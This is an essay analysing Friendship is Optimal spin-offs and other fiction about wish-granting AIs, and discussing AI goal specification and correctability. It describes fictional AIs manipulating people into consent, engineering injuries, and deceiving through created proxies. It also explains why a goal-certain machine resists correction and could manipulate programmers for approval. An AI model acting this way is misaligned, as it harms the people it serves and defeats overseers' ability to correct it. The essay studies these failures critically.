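Iceman set up a group for Optimalverse stories on FIMFiction, the largest archive of My Little Pony fan fiction. The archive has more than 150,000 stories, according to the encyclopaedia article *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic fan fiction*, and the Optimalverse is a small part of it. TV Tropes' page on *Friendship is Optimal* links to separate pages for five of the derivative works: *Caelum Est Conterrens*, *Always Say No*, *The Law Offices of Artemis, Stella & Beat*, *Let's Play: Equestria Online!* and the series *The Horizonverse*.

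The Rules of the Optimalverse fill in several points that the novella leaves open. Authors generally keep CelestAI's goal, her need for consent, the change from human to pony and the slow emptying of the Earth. They invent new people for her to deal with, and decide how roughly she treats them and what she can build. One author gives her robot ponies, and another describes a shard with its own Internet. The stories also refer to one another. *Always Say No* alludes to an event in *Caelum Est Conterrens*, and its hero mentions an attack in Topeka that happens in *The Law Offices*.

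Chatoyance (2016), in *My Recent Polish MLP Magazine Interview!*, says that all drama is suffering, and CelestAI removes nearly all suffering from the lives of those she uploads. That leaves "a travelogue about being content and satisfied", so most Optimalverse stories end soon after the hero emigrates. Others jump to the distant future. The writer Skyros considered that ending for his own story but dropped it because he had nothing new to add. An author who wants conflict therefore does better to write about people who haven't yet agreed to emigrate.

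### Greg, who always says no

About 55,000 humans are left on Earth in Defoloce's *Friendship is Optimal: Always Say No*, and CelestAI expects the number to fall to about 50,000 by the end of the year. Greg, a former US soldier who served in Afghanistan, fetches those who want to upload but can't reach a centre. CelestAI tells him where to find people and supplies, sometimes by consulting the memories of people who have uploaded, and controls the power and water for him. Greg refuses to upload, and when he asks why she has stopped trying to persuade him, she replies that he always says no.

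CelestAI would like Greg safe in Equestria, but he is more useful to her outside. Suppose, to invent some figures, that each mission has a 2% chance of killing him and otherwise saves one person who would have died. He would save about fifty people on average before he died, so she risks losing one emigrant to gain fifty. A mission may also leave him hurt or tired enough to agree to upload. She spreads a legend about "the Man in White" among the isolated survivors, whom the story calls blackouts, to make them more willing to upload.

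Greg's work is horrible. The first man he rescues is drinking himself to death, and Greg has to make him vomit. Keith, a former investment banker, believes that burning all the world's cash will revive the economy, and he ties Greg to a pile of it. Keith's daughter partly frees Greg, and then the fire kills her and her father. A soldier who has lived alone too long tosses Greg a loaded pistol and charges at him with a knife, to see which of them will survive. Greg is furious with CelestAI when she sends him to kill a dangerous blackout. His parents have already emigrated, and CelestAI says they ask her every day how much longer he will stay away.

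Greg refuses because he thinks Equestria is an amusement park where nothing he did would matter. "Out here, I can still matter," he says. He has a point, since nobody in Equestria needs a man to carry them to safety. But his reason for staying lasts only as long as people outside need him, and every rescue leaves fewer who do.

TV Tropes contributors also accuse him of doublethink. He suggests that uploading kills people, yet he believes he is saving those he takes to the centres, and he doesn't want to think of his uploaded family as dead. These beliefs are consistent enough when he takes a patient who would otherwise die that day, but not when he takes someone who is healthy and only tired of living in ruins.

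CelestAI has been building robot ponies that can do Greg's job. Once they are ready, she gains nothing from his missions and risks losing him for good each day he spends outside. She sends him on a rescue where she hopes he will catch a deadly strain of influenza, but by luck he doesn't. She also tells him that she no longer needs him, and he breaks down and tries to drink his sorrows away. He accepts a last mission despite repeated warnings that it will kill him. CelestAI lets an explosion tear off one of his arms and part of a leg and blind him in one eye. A robot in the form of Fluttershy, a gentle pony from the cartoon, then offers to upload him before he bleeds to death.

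Defoloce waits two chapters to reveal that Greg said yes. Greg wakes on a tropical beach as a pony with wings, and bursts into tears over his first decent breakfast in years. CelestAI tells him he has a martyr complex, and admits how far she went to get him there.

She could easily have lost him, but the gamble makes sense given her goal. Suppose she thought he had a 20% chance of ever agreeing to upload if she left him alone, and a 90% chance if he was bleeding to death. His dying without uploading would be the same loss to her in either case, so the explosion would improve her chances. His pain would matter little to her compared with millions of years of satisfaction.

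Greg had already helped CelestAI do much the same thing to somebody else. Red Pearl, a violent escaped convict known to him only by her pony name, lives alone on a college campus full of traps. He shoots her a second after entering her room, and the wound is mortal but leaves her enough time to upload. He then acts tough while CelestAI gently persuades her to come to a centre. He was probably right to shoot, because Red Pearl was planning to murder him. But the wound also got Red Pearl to give the consent CelestAI needed, and CelestAI later used the same method on Greg. CelestAI says of such agreements that "intent and consent need not be congruent."

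### Ryan Szilard and the story he is in

Skyros's *Friendship is Optimal: Veritas Vos Liberabit* ("the truth will set you free", 2015) begins much earlier, when people might still be able to stop CelestAI. Ryan Szilard, an AI researcher, worries that Hanna's studio, Hofvarpnir, is working on a general artificial intelligence, one that could handle nearly any intellectual task. He is right, and he knows enough to be dangerous to CelestAI. He is also depressed, because his wife Amy, another AI researcher, is dead and he blames himself.

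The early chapters are a spy story, with government contacts and a fake interview, but CelestAI is already steering Ryan through a human alias. According to readers' comments, she uses people like him to track down other AIs and then discredits them. She gets him fired in a way that tempts him towards suicide. Once he is isolated with a PonyPad, she offers to bring Amy back, and he agrees and emigrates.

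Ryan becomes a pegasus called Mistral, and the restored Amy is a unicorn called Crystal Seed. They drift apart. Crystal asks CelestAI to expand her working memory so that she can hold about seventy things in mind at once instead of about seven. She wanted more, but CelestAI warns her that a mind with too much working memory tends to prefer elaborate theories that fit the evidence too closely. Crystal now talks almost only to others who have made similar changes. Mistral doesn't want to follow her. He marries Pear Blossom, an immensely strong pony who wants to explore foreign lands, and they prepare to leave on an airship.

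In the last chapter, Luna asks Mistral whether he understands his own nature. "I never really learned how to be an ape," he tells her. He says that his thoughts were too rushed, that he was scared of dying, and that he learned a lot about the world but stayed ignorant about himself and other people, which made everyone unhappy. His campaign against Hofvarpnir addressed a real danger, but fear and grief probably drove it at least as much as concern for humanity did. CelestAI could offer him endless life and his wife, so he gave her less trouble than an opponent who wanted nothing for himself would have.

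Ryan also learns that the marriage he had been mourning was worse than he remembered. One reader called the relationship toxic, and another thought guilt over Amy's death had kept him from seeing its problems. A third would have preferred a story in which a happy couple emigrate together and still drift apart, because CelestAI can always create ponies who suit each of them slightly better. That plot would have been more disturbing, since it could happen to almost anyone. Skyros broadly accepted readers' complaints that the story was too fast and not coherent enough, and blamed his inexperience with fiction.

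Skyros begins the last chapter with a passage from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who calls man "a story-telling animal". MacIntyre argues that people can't work out what to do until they know which stories they are part of. A soldier and a deserter may run down the same road, and what each should do next depends on how he got there. People are born into families and quarrels that already exist, so they don't start these stories themselves.

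Ryan thinks he is in a story about a man who exposes a dangerous machine, and he acts accordingly. But CelestAI is turning him from an obstacle into an emigrant, and the more energetically he plays the investigator, the more useful he is to her. By the end he sees himself differently. Skyros writes that Mistral has "pronounced a coda on the plot of his old life" and begun one set only in Equestria.

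MacIntyre also says that people tell stories that aspire to truth, which is a problem for Mistral's new story. The ponies call his airship a zeppelin, though none of them has heard of the *Hindenburg* and the word comes from the name of a German count in a world they never knew. Luna points out that his own name and every other word he uses also come from that world. Mistral replies that such worries feel more and more abstract. He doesn't like to think about the details of his human life, and has considered having CelestAI replace them with an invented pony past. His summary of himself may well be accurate. But the people who shape an ordinary life have their own plans and can't see how it will turn out, whereas CelestAI can predict what Mistral will conclude and arrange his life so that he is happy with it.

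### A friend made to order

According to TV Tropes' *The Horizonverse*, Syke Jr's series follows Silver Star, a human who has become a unicorn, and Gingersnap, a pony CelestAI created. Gingersnap is thus the same kind of character as David's Butterscotch. The stories deal with grief and the difficulty of coping with a paradise.

Silver Star is asexual, and CelestAI made Gingersnap asexual to suit him. She is perfectly happy with this, but TV Tropes' *YMMV / The Horizonverse* describes it as horrifying because CelestAI decided a major part of her life for another person's benefit. If Silver Star had himself changed, Gingersnap would agree to be changed too.

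CelestAI designed Gingersnap to fit one particular stranger, which human parents can't do with a child. Her not having chosen her desires isn't enough of an objection by itself, since nobody chooses the desires they are born with. Her contentment is real, but CelestAI made her to feel it. Asking for her consent before changing her would not protect her much either, because CelestAI designed the mind that would give it.

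### Whether anyone can resist

In Iceman's story, the last man on Earth refuses CelestAI until he dies. Later stories also include organised opposition, which does much worse. In *Always Say No*, a violent movement called the Neo-Luddites captures Greg and a former general, Hugo Pelwicz. The Neo-Luddites plan to shoot both men in the open, where CelestAI will see it by satellite. But she controls every satellite, and the two men escape.

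Hugo once had far better means of fighting CelestAI than the Neo-Luddites do. She installed an uploading centre inside one of his military bunkers and persuaded his men to emigrate in front of him. When several countries launched nuclear weapons as society collapsed, she took over the systems, diverted the missiles and kept them from exploding. When the Neo-Luddites later question Hugo about the military's remaining assets, he answers them because he no longer cares.

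In *The Law Offices of Artemis, Stella & Beat*, CelestAI deliberately leaks the location of one of her older server farms to an anti-AI group, which destroys it. According to TV Tropes, the public believes that the attack killed a huge number of people, and this wins her political support for a law called the PON-E Act. The equipment at the site was only two or three years ahead of human designs, so she also seems less frightening than she is. The attackers had no way of knowing that she wanted them to succeed, and anyone planning to attack another of her sites would have the same problem.

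Greg does make CelestAI back down once, after she refuses to upload a child unless he uploads too. Her goal makes this threat hard to carry out. If Greg keeps refusing, she can upload the child or nobody, and she gains nothing by letting the child die when she could satisfy the child's values. She might accept that loss to make Greg take her later threats more seriously, but she evidently doesn't think it is worth it. The explosion works better for her because she only has to let it happen and then offer help. A person who understands her goal can therefore sometimes win a concession for somebody who wants to enter Equestria, but it is much harder to use that knowledge to stay out.

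Greg opposes CelestAI only in refusing to emigrate himself, and for most of the story even this refusal helps her, because he brings her people she could not otherwise have reached. Hugo, who sees his younger self in Greg, warns him that Greg's reasons for doing this work "won't keep you going forever."

### Whether to believe her

Greg depends on CelestAI for most of what he knows about the rest of the world. He learns from Hugo, a general, that several small nuclear weapons went off in different countries and that she kept this out of the news. She did it to prevent a panic, which may have been kind. But Greg didn't know she had left anything out, and he might never have found out if he hadn't met Hugo.

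CelestAI also lets Greg watch his parents in Equestria, who happen to be talking about him. He decides that she has faked the scene, partly because the timing is too convenient and partly because his parents seem to be acting out of character. TV Tropes contributors reply that the conversation could easily be real, and that his parents' odd behaviour doesn't show that she faked it, because she could imitate them perfectly if she wanted to. They are right, but for the same reason a perfect likeness wouldn't show that the scene was real. If Greg thought beforehand that there was a 60% chance his parents were alive and missing him, and CelestAI could produce an equally convincing scene either way, he should still think 60% afterwards.

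Several dead characters also reappear in Equestria. CelestAI presumably builds them from information she has collected and the memories of people who knew them, and Defoloce leaves it unclear whether they are more than a comforting lie. After Amy's return in *Veritas Vos Liberabit*, one reader wondered whether CelestAI had planned for Crystal Seed to disappoint Ryan, so that he would come to accept the kind of life CelestAI preferred for him. Another thought CelestAI had known from the start that Amy wouldn't satisfy him and had brought her back to get him to upload. Ryan can't settle the question by asking Crystal, because she could be honest with him and still not know why CelestAI made her as she did.

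Iceman's CelestAI seldom tells outright lies, but Defoloce shows that this should give a cautious person little comfort, because she can create someone who sincerely says what she needs said. Before Greg's last mission, he gets help from Hanna, in her form as Princess Luna. CelestAI could have deceived him by controlling an imitation Hanna herself, but she instead creates a modified version of Hanna who presumably believes what she tells him. Greg therefore couldn't detect the deception by listening for a lie.

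CelestAI is much franker once Greg has emigrated. She had promised to use fewer euphemisms with him after finding that he valued bluntness more than she had calculated. Her confession about the explosion fits that promise, and it may be completely true. She also risks nothing by confessing, because he has already agreed and has no human body to go back to.

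## Three shorter stories about machines that grant wishes

Greg spends a whole novel saying no to CelestAI, who can't upload him until he stops. The characters in three shorter stories from outside the Optimalverse have much less time to object, and some of the machines heed objections more than others.

### With Folded Hands

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in 1947 in Astounding Science Fiction, which had printed Asimov's "Runaround" five years earlier. Everything its robots, called humanoids, do follows from the Prime Directive: "To serve and obey, and guard men from harm." Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, which compares the two writers' robots, finds the same basic points in this directive as in Asimov's Three Laws. But Asimov ranked his laws, while the Prime Directive doesn't specify what a humanoid should do when somebody orders it to leave him in danger. In practice,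 guarding always comes first.

Underhill, the hero, sells old-fashioned androids in the small town of Two Rivers. They are so clumsy that he has to tell them slowly, twice, to set the table. One afternoon he finds a new shop run entirely by humanoids, and the next morning one of them is waiting in his office. It asks him to sign over his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. He shouts at it to get out. Although humanoids are supposed to obey people, it stays long enough to lay the form on his desk.

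The humanoids really are useful, which Schlock Value's *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021) considers the genius of the story. They offer free trials, and almost everyone who tries a humanoid wants to keep it. One of Underhill's salesmen takes one home, it tells him he no longer has to work, and he resigns by telephone. The bank has received a very large deposit from the Institute and won't lend Underhill any more money. The humanoids take over his town without hurting anybody.

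The humanoids also define harm very broadly. When Underhill drives through a stop light in a rage, the humanoid that pulls him over explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It adds that the town won't need police once everyone is completely supervised. According to the Kirkus review of *The Humanoids*, the humanoids eventually forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new. People also give up things that the humanoids haven't forbidden. Underhill's daughter, who was going to be a great musician, quits her lessons because she will never play as well as a humanoid.

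The Prime Directive doesn't mention happiness, but the humanoids treat unhappiness as a kind of harm and boast that they have eliminated it on many planets. If someone remains unhappy under their care, they operate on that person's brain. They have told Underhill that they can't injure a human being except to prevent a greater injury to another. Presumably they don't count the surgery as an injury, since the patient feels better afterwards.

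The humanoid in Underhill's office invites him to consult a lawyer and to sign whenever he likes, as if he could refuse, but it also tells him, "You have no choice, really". This is true, because within a day he has no customers and no credit. Later, people can't refuse supervision or surgery, and the humanoids prevent suicide.

Underhill's lodger, a sick old man called Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. An earlier discovery of his had led to a war that destroyed his home planet, so he built machines that would protect people and that no human, including himself, could tamper with. This leaves him in much the same position as Lawrence with his Debugger. He and Underhill build a device to attack the central brain that controls all the humanoids, but it fails. The humanoids then operate on Sledge. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, their explanation is that a brain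 tumour had made him imagine he was their creator. Sledge wakes up cheerful and remembers nothing that could contradict them.

On the way home, Underhill hastily assures the humanoid beside him that he is perfectly happy and won't need an operation. He is lying, and he sits with his hands folded because he has nothing left to do.

In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson explained where the story came from. He wrote it just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people wonder whether other well-meant inventions would end in disaster. He also had an unfinished story about an astronaut whose robot companion could withstand heat, gravity and radiation that would kill a man. From this he got his theme, that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive."

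Williamson noticed a more personal source only when he looked back at the story much later. He had spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Mexico, in a house with a mud floor and scorpions. His mother was terrified for him and kept him too long in a crib his father had built. He felt overprotected by people he "couldn't hate because I loved them." He admits that the scorpions were real, and the comparison is fair because the humanoids also protect people from real dangers, such as traffic. The anthologist Martin Greenberg, quoted in Tangent Online's *Dimension X*, connects the story with Williamson's interest in "freedom vs. social control", but the crib probably better explains why the humanoids are so gentle.

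Williamson then wrote a novel, *The Humanoids*, in which people fight the robots with psychic powers, an idea he got from the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell. He meant to end it with the humanoids acquiring these powers and brainwashing people into thinking they were happy. He told McCaffery that the published ending was ambiguous and that no two of about fifty newspaper reviewers read it the same way. He was much happier with the original story, which he said came out exactly as he wanted.

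### Failed Utopia #4-2

In Yudkowsky's "Failed Utopia #4-2", which he posted in January 2009, the machine's maker wants it to make people happy. He knows that a one-sentence instruction like the one Sledge gave his machines won't be enough, and he is so afraid of the result that he adds a long list of precautions.

Stephen, a married man, wakes up in a stone cell and notices that he falls too slowly. His scars have faded and a missing fingertip has grown back. In the corner a woman more beautiful than anyone he has ever met is weeping and insisting that none of this is her fault. A wizened figure, through which the machine speaks, explains the rest. Stephen is on Mars with the other men, and his wife is on Venus with the other women. The machine has concluded that men and women can make each other only moderately happy, so it has created a new partner for each of them who will do much better.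 (The planets are a joke about a best-selling book of relationship advice.)

Several of the precautions have worked. The machine hasn't killed anybody, and it has made people young and healthy. It isn't allowed to rewrite their minds, so Stephen still loves his wife and can still be horrified. This rule also partly explains the new partners, since the machine can't adjust husbands and wives to suit each other but can create new people who suit them.

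The maker included an off switch. The machine has to die if ninety per cent of humanity wants it dead, and it expects that to happen soon. Unlike the regret button in Yudkowsky's burning building, this switch seems to work, but only after the machine has moved everyone, and destroying the machine won't bring Stephen's wife back from Venus.

The list left out the value people place on staying involved with the particular men and women they already love. Yudkowsky had argued the day before, in an essay on the same subject, that replacing human lovers with artificial ones designed to please would cut people off from one another. Stephen has no choice about the separation. He could still refuse the woman in the cell, but she is kind and suffering too, and the machine has designed her so that he will probably come to love her. The story ends with both of them still in the cell.

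Some readers on LessWrong thought this sounded wonderful, and one called it an enormous improvement on the world as it is. They had reasonable grounds, since nobody in the story gets old or ill, everybody has a devoted companion, and half the human race is still around. A reader without a husband or wife would also give up much less than Stephen does. Yudkowsky replied that he would probably press a button to swap the real world for the story's, because people are dying now and the survivors would have longer to build a better machine. About 150,000 people die every day, so roughly a million would die during even a week's hesitation. He still didn't think the story's world was worth aiming for.

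Others objected to the story itself. One commenter complained that it treats women only as objects of romance and sex, since Stephen doesn't seem to miss any female colleagues or anybody he played board games with. Another replied that the machine doesn't speak for Yudkowsky, and that he was showing one of countless ways a machine could get human values almost right. Both could be correct. The machine is supposed to have a stunted view of what men and women are to each other, but Stephen is human and could have pointed this out.

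### Utopia, LOL?

Jamie Wahls's *Utopia, LOL?* (Strange Horizons, 2017) is by far the funniest of the three. Its machine, Allocator, is responsible for "the safety and flourishing of intelligent life". This goal is broader than Prime Intellect's or CelestAI's because it doesn't depend on who counts as human.

Nearly everyone now lives as software in trillions of simulated universes. Charlie Wilcox, who had cancer when he had himself frozen long ago, wakes to find that tiny machines in the air are curing him. His guide is Kit, who is proud of being able to wait eleven seconds. She turns him into a bird without warning. When he asks for another guide, Allocator tells him that Kit is one of the more relatable people available and most humans would now seem to him like frightening aliens. Kit enjoys a simulation in which she is a floor tile.

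Charlie then chooses Middle-earth, which Allocator has highlighted in a list of options. After ten years among perfect elves he is extremely bored and decides he wants to do something useful for other people, and Allocator has a job for him.

Allocator's programmers feared it might wipe out humanity by accident, so they gave it limits. It can't leave its location, extend its influence beyond the solar system, or create or duplicate intelligent beings. People keep copying themselves and having children, and Allocator won't interfere because reproduction matters so much to them. They need more and more matter to run on, but Allocator isn't allowed to fetch it. It wants Charlie to pilot a probe to nearby stars and find out whether they would make good human habitats. He would have to go alone, because even staying in contact with him would count as extending its influence.

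The programmers, who wanted to confine the machine's effects to one solar system, probably wouldn't have been reassured. The machine has found that it is allowed to build the probe, choose the pilot and arrange for him to want to go. The ban on duplicating minds is no more effective. Earlier in the story, Allocator tells Kit that it predicts her choices by running an identical copy of her mind. Either Wahls made a mistake, or Allocator doesn't count a copy made for prediction as a duplicate.

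The new stars won't meet the demand for long, either. Suppose, for example, that the population doubles every century and has already used up all the usable matter around the Sun. A thousand more stars, each with as much usable matter, would sustain that growth for about another thousand years.

Allocator is stricter about consent than any other machine in these stories. Before it uploads Charlie, it refuses to accept "I suppose so" and then "Yeah", and waits for a "Yes". It also warns him that he has a one in five chance of never returning from the mission. Kit realises that Allocator must have revived Charlie for this, and that it used her and the birds to steer him towards the dull elves. Allocator replies, "Yes, that's all true." Charlie thinks for a few seconds and consents anyway. He knows far more about what he is agreeing to than Lars did in *Friendship Is Optimal*, but he learns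 of the manipulation only because Kit works it out, and by then Allocator has made him want to go.

Kit holds his hands until the wall closes over them. Allocator then shows her the hangar, where only a few probes are left. She understands she has done this many times before, each time with another revived patient whom she has forgotten. At those odds, ten such missions would have about an 89% chance of losing somebody. Allocator says it is sorry. It needs a guide who is fond of Charlie and doesn't know what is coming, so it needs her to give up her memory of him. She is free to say no, and she tells it she doesn't really want to forget. But she wants other people to have the stars, so she consents, as Allocator must have predicted.

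Underhill still has his family, his house and his health at the end of Williamson's story, but he has no work and can't safely admit that he minds. Stephen loses his wife, and if the machine is right about him, he will eventually stop wanting her back. Charlie gives up everyone he knows and possibly his life for a job he is eager to do. Kit loses her friend and then her memory of him, so she will greet the next patient as cheerfully as she greeted Charlie.

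## How the written goals fail in different ways

Prime Intellect, CelestAI and Williamson's humanoids all follow their written goals faithfully, but the wording of each goal affects what people lose and whether anyone can get it back.

| | Prime Intellect | CelestAI | The humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Prevent harm to humans, then obey them, then protect itself | Satisfy human values through friendship and ponies | Serve and obey, and guard men from harm |
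| Limits | No altering people without permission and no interpreting their minds, unless a worse violation is at stake | No uploading or mind-changing without consent, and no direct coercion as her program defines it | No injuring a person except to prevent a greater injury to another |
| Who counts | Probably anything that began in a human body and still has desires the machine can satisfy | Anything with a brain structured enough like a human one | Human beings on any planet |
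| Who can correct it | Lawrence can propose changes, but the First Law Arbitrator can reject them | Nobody, once she is running | Nobody, because Sledge wanted it that way |
| What is lost | Permanent death, the old universe and any say over the rules | The living Earth, many alien species and life outside Equestria | Work, risk and the freedom to be unhappy |

### Five deaths a day

A machine that follows the laws in strict order of priority compares two plans on the First Law and considers the Second only if they tie, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letters of two words only when the first letters match.

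Suppose Prime Intellect has cured disease and ageing but hasn't yet replaced the universe, and each of five billion people still has a one-in-a-billion chance of dying in an accident on any given day. That makes five expected deaths a day. At that rate a person could expect to live about 2.7 million years, and few people would give up much to reduce the risk further. Now suppose the machine could reduce the expected deaths to 4.9 a day by refusing one harmless-looking request from every person on Earth. Under strict priority it would have to refuse them. It would even have to refuse a thousand requests from each person for the same reduction, because it considers wishes only when choosing between plans with equal expected deaths.

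A machine would need an exchange rate to weigh wishes against deaths, and the First Law doesn't have one. Refusing five billion wishes to prevent a tenth of a death comes to fifty billion wishes per life, so the machine would refuse them only if it valued a life at more than that. People apply some such rate whenever they accept the small risk of dying on a drive to a restaurant, though they rarely work it out.

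Taken literally, this leaves the Second Law with almost nothing to decide, because two plans hardly ever carry exactly the same risk. Yet Prime Intellect spends nearly six centuries granting wishes. The Change makes this possible by letting the machine revive anyone who dies. Most requests then carry the same expected number of permanent deaths, zero, so the machine is free to obey them. The humanoids work in a physical world where death is permanent, so they can always make somebody slightly safer by forbidding one more thing.

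### CelestAI's goal as a sum

CelestAI has only one quantity to increase. Iceman gives her goal in words, but it can also take the form of a constrained maximisation, which means finding the highest value of something among the options that certain limits leave open:

Choose the plan p in K that maximises E[ Σ Sᵢ(p) ], adding up over every i in H

- p is a plan, covering everything CelestAI might do from now on.
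- K is the set of plans that break none of Hanna's limits, such as the consent rule.
- H is everyone who meets the definition of human.
- Sᵢ(p) is how far plan p satisfies the values of person i over that person's whole life, counting only satisfaction that comes through friendship and ponies.
- Σ means adding these amounts up, and E means taking the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

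Friendship and ponies fit the story better as a filter on what counts towards the score than as a rule in K about what CelestAI may do. With a filter, she may satisfy people in other ways, but these earn no score. A rule would forbid much of what she does, since negotiating contracts, deleting research and dismantling planets involve little friendship.

A plan that uploads one person without consent falls outside K, and CelestAI has to reject it even if it would satisfy everybody else for a billion years. Her limits are as absolute as the First Law, but they only rule plans out. The formula does not require her to minimize doubtful agreements, and a plan barely inside K is as acceptable as one well inside it. The highest total is often at the edge of K, so she has a strong incentive to influence whether people consent.

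The First Law also has a natural stopping point, since expected harm can't fall below zero, whereas the sum of satisfied values can keep growing as long as another galaxy can provide more computing power.

Hanna's phrase doesn't specify whether CelestAI should add up people's satisfaction or average it. Suppose the ponies CelestAI invents belong to H, which seems likely given Iceman's remark that she values them as much as humans. One billion emigrants with 10 units of satisfaction each have a total of 10 billion units, and a hundred billion invented ponies with one unit each have a total of 100 billion. If CelestAI had to choose between the two groups, she would prefer the ponies if she added and the emigrants if she averaged. The emigrants' future could therefore depend on which method she uses.

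### Harm and values

To recognise harm, a machine needs some idea of how a person ought to be. Prime Intellect uses a nurse's body as its model of health, and the humanoids use cheerfulness as their model. Neither has any reason to ask why a person wants to be healthy or safe. The word "values" in CelestAI's goal is much better, because it covers whatever a person cares about without needing a list. CelestAI can let David struggle with a puzzle, whereas a machine that guarded him from frustration might solve it for him.

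CelestAI satisfies people's values without judging them, even when those values are cruel. The Eldraeverse post *Friendship is Optimal* compares her with the Transcend, a machine from the Eldraeverse setting. The Transcend would also provide friendship and ponies to anybody whose "optimal solution-set" included them, but with ethical constraints and tighter rules on consent.

The Transcend would also offer ponies only to people they suit. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes this difference using the terms "supergoal" and "subgoal". A supergoal is something a mind values in itself. A subgoal is a step towards something else, and it has value only while the mind expects it to lead there. Driving to work is a subgoal of getting to work, so a woman who loses her car keys takes the train. A chess program tries to keep its queen only because this helps it win.

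Hasbro needed ponies to sell a game, so they were a subgoal, but Hanna wrote them into the supergoal. If she had told CelestAI to satisfy people's values and suggested ponies as a good way to start, CelestAI could have stopped using ponies with Lars as soon as she saw how much he disliked them. Under the actual goal, CelestAI has to get around his dislike.

### Wants as stated and wants on reflection

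Prime Intellect mostly goes by what people say, because Lawrence has forbidden it to interpret their minds. It therefore can't tell a passing impulse from a settled wish. When a Death Jockey begs for rescue, it has two contradictory orders and can't find out which one she will later be glad it obeyed.

CelestAI judges what would satisfy Lars by his underlying values, whatever he says about ponies, yet she accepts his spoken consent to being uploaded when he is drunk. She could have told from her knowledge of his mind how little the words meant, but the rule requiring consent doesn't make her use that knowledge. Hanna could have prevented much of this problem by requiring CelestAI to judge consent by a person's underlying values too.

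In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a remedy called Coherent Extrapolated Volition. A machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes coincided. This resembles the ideal preference theories that Muehlhauser and Helm recommend, applied to everyone at once. Yudkowsky also wanted a higher standard for acting than for holding back. The machine could fairly readily stop something that people's wiser selves would predictably regret, but it would need much stronger agreement to do something that nobody alive could understand.

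That last condition would probably have blocked the Change. Some people would want to live forever in Cyberspace even after long thought, but Caroline is probably not the only one who wouldn't, and replacing the universe for all of them is the opposite of holding back. The proposal might also have helped Lars, since it is based on what he would want with better information rather than what he would agree to after a month of misery.

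The proposal also has problems. To extrapolate anybody's wishes, a machine has to model people's minds in detail, which Lawrence's second rule prohibits. People might disagree more as they learned more, which would leave the machine with little to do. Somebody also has to decide which changes count as improvements. Making Lars "more the person he wished to be" depends on which of his wishes the machine takes seriously, even if making him better informed seems harmless. CelestAI could claim that Hoppy Times is Lars with his prejudices removed. The machine would have the advantage of studying an imagined Lars and leaving the real one alone, but the proposal would still need a way to reject CelestAI's claim.

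### Who is human

In the formula, anybody outside H adds nothing to the total, however intelligent they are or much they suffer. The same is true of the First Law and the Prime Directive. Understanding aliens better would not change this. CelestAI could understand a species perfectly and still find that its planet was worth more as hardware. TV Tropes' list of the story's nightmares includes the question of what such planets had to endure while she harvested them.

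A wider definition of "human" isn't necessarily kinder, because the machine interferes with everyone the definition covers. If Prime Intellect had counted the inhabitants of its four hundred alien worlds as human, it would have had to protect them from every accident and probably put them in Cyberspace too. A species that CelestAI counts as human keeps its minds, but she will keep trying to persuade its members to become ponies until they agree. Under all of these goals, the machine either owns the other species it meets or looks after them.

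A limit could have protected aliens better than the goal did. Hanna might have kept H narrow and added a rule to K that forbade touching any planet with intelligent life. CelestAI would then have had to go around the aliens, with no duty to make them happy. A mistake in this rule would be less likely to turn a whole species into ponies, though the rule would still need a definition of intelligent life, which has its own hard cases.

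### No way to correct the goal

In Williams's novel, Blake assumes that Lawrence can override Prime Intellect's refusal to appear with him in public. Lawrence replies that he can't, but that it would undoubtedly change its mind if he could convince it that he was safe from snipers. So he can correct its beliefs about the world, but he can't persuade it that a man may risk being shot for his work, because that would mean changing what it counts as a reason.

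Yudkowsky shows why a machine that is certain of its supergoals should resist such a change. Suppose it has three and its programmer wants to delete one. Its future self will work towards all three if it stops him, but only two if it doesn't. The machine judges both futures by its current goals, so it scores them three out of three and two out of three. It therefore stops him, even if it doesn't dislike him or fear dying.

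His solution, which he calls external reference semantics, is to have the machine treat its supergoals as hypotheses about something outside itself, which could be wrong. The programmers' statements then count as evidence about the right goal. In his example, the machine is 90% sure that some action is "Friendly", his term for behaviour that benefits humans and doesn't harm them. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the action is Friendly in 90,000. Programmers object to it in only 9 of these, but they object in 9,000 of the 10,000 worlds where it isn't Friendly. An objection therefore leaves the machine about 99.9% sure that the action is unFriendly.

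Lawrence's attempt to add his third rule would have given a machine like this strong evidence that it had misunderstood what he meant by harm. But the First Law Arbitrator only checks whether the new rule conflicts with what the First Law already requires.

In Yudkowsky's example, the programmers' silence also counts as evidence. They are more likely to speak up about bad actions than good ones, so if they say nothing, the machine's confidence in an action rises from 90% to about 95%. Lawrence says nothing for several minutes after Prime Intellect announces that it will explore the nearby terrain. A machine using these figures would have gone ahead slightly more confidently, although it ought to give less weight to the silence of a man who has just watched somebody vanish.

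Yudkowsky warns that uncertain supergoals aren't safe on their own. If the machine's goal shifts whenever a programmer types approval, its real goal may turn out to be getting approval. It could then get approval by manipulating the programmer, which CelestAI would be very good at.

Lawrence and Sledge also had sensible reasons for making their machines hard to change. Lawrence wanted to keep the military out, and Sledge had seen what people did with his earlier discovery. If Prime Intellect had accepted corrections from anyone at the keyboard, Blake could have turned it into a weapon. Yudkowsky wants a machine to respond to its programmers' intentions, including their intentions about how independent of them it should become. In principle, this would let Lawrence revise the machine's goals and prevent Blake from doing so, but the machine would have to judge correctly whose intentions to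 follow and when.

### What happens to whatever the list leaves out

Each of these goals names a few things and leaves others out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about when such omissions are bound to lead to a bad outcome. In their model, a human always wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. The human gives a robot a proxy goal that lists only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes its score on the proxy.

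One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They want the sum of the four to be high, but the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. They include only revenue and engagement in the written goal, partly because community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

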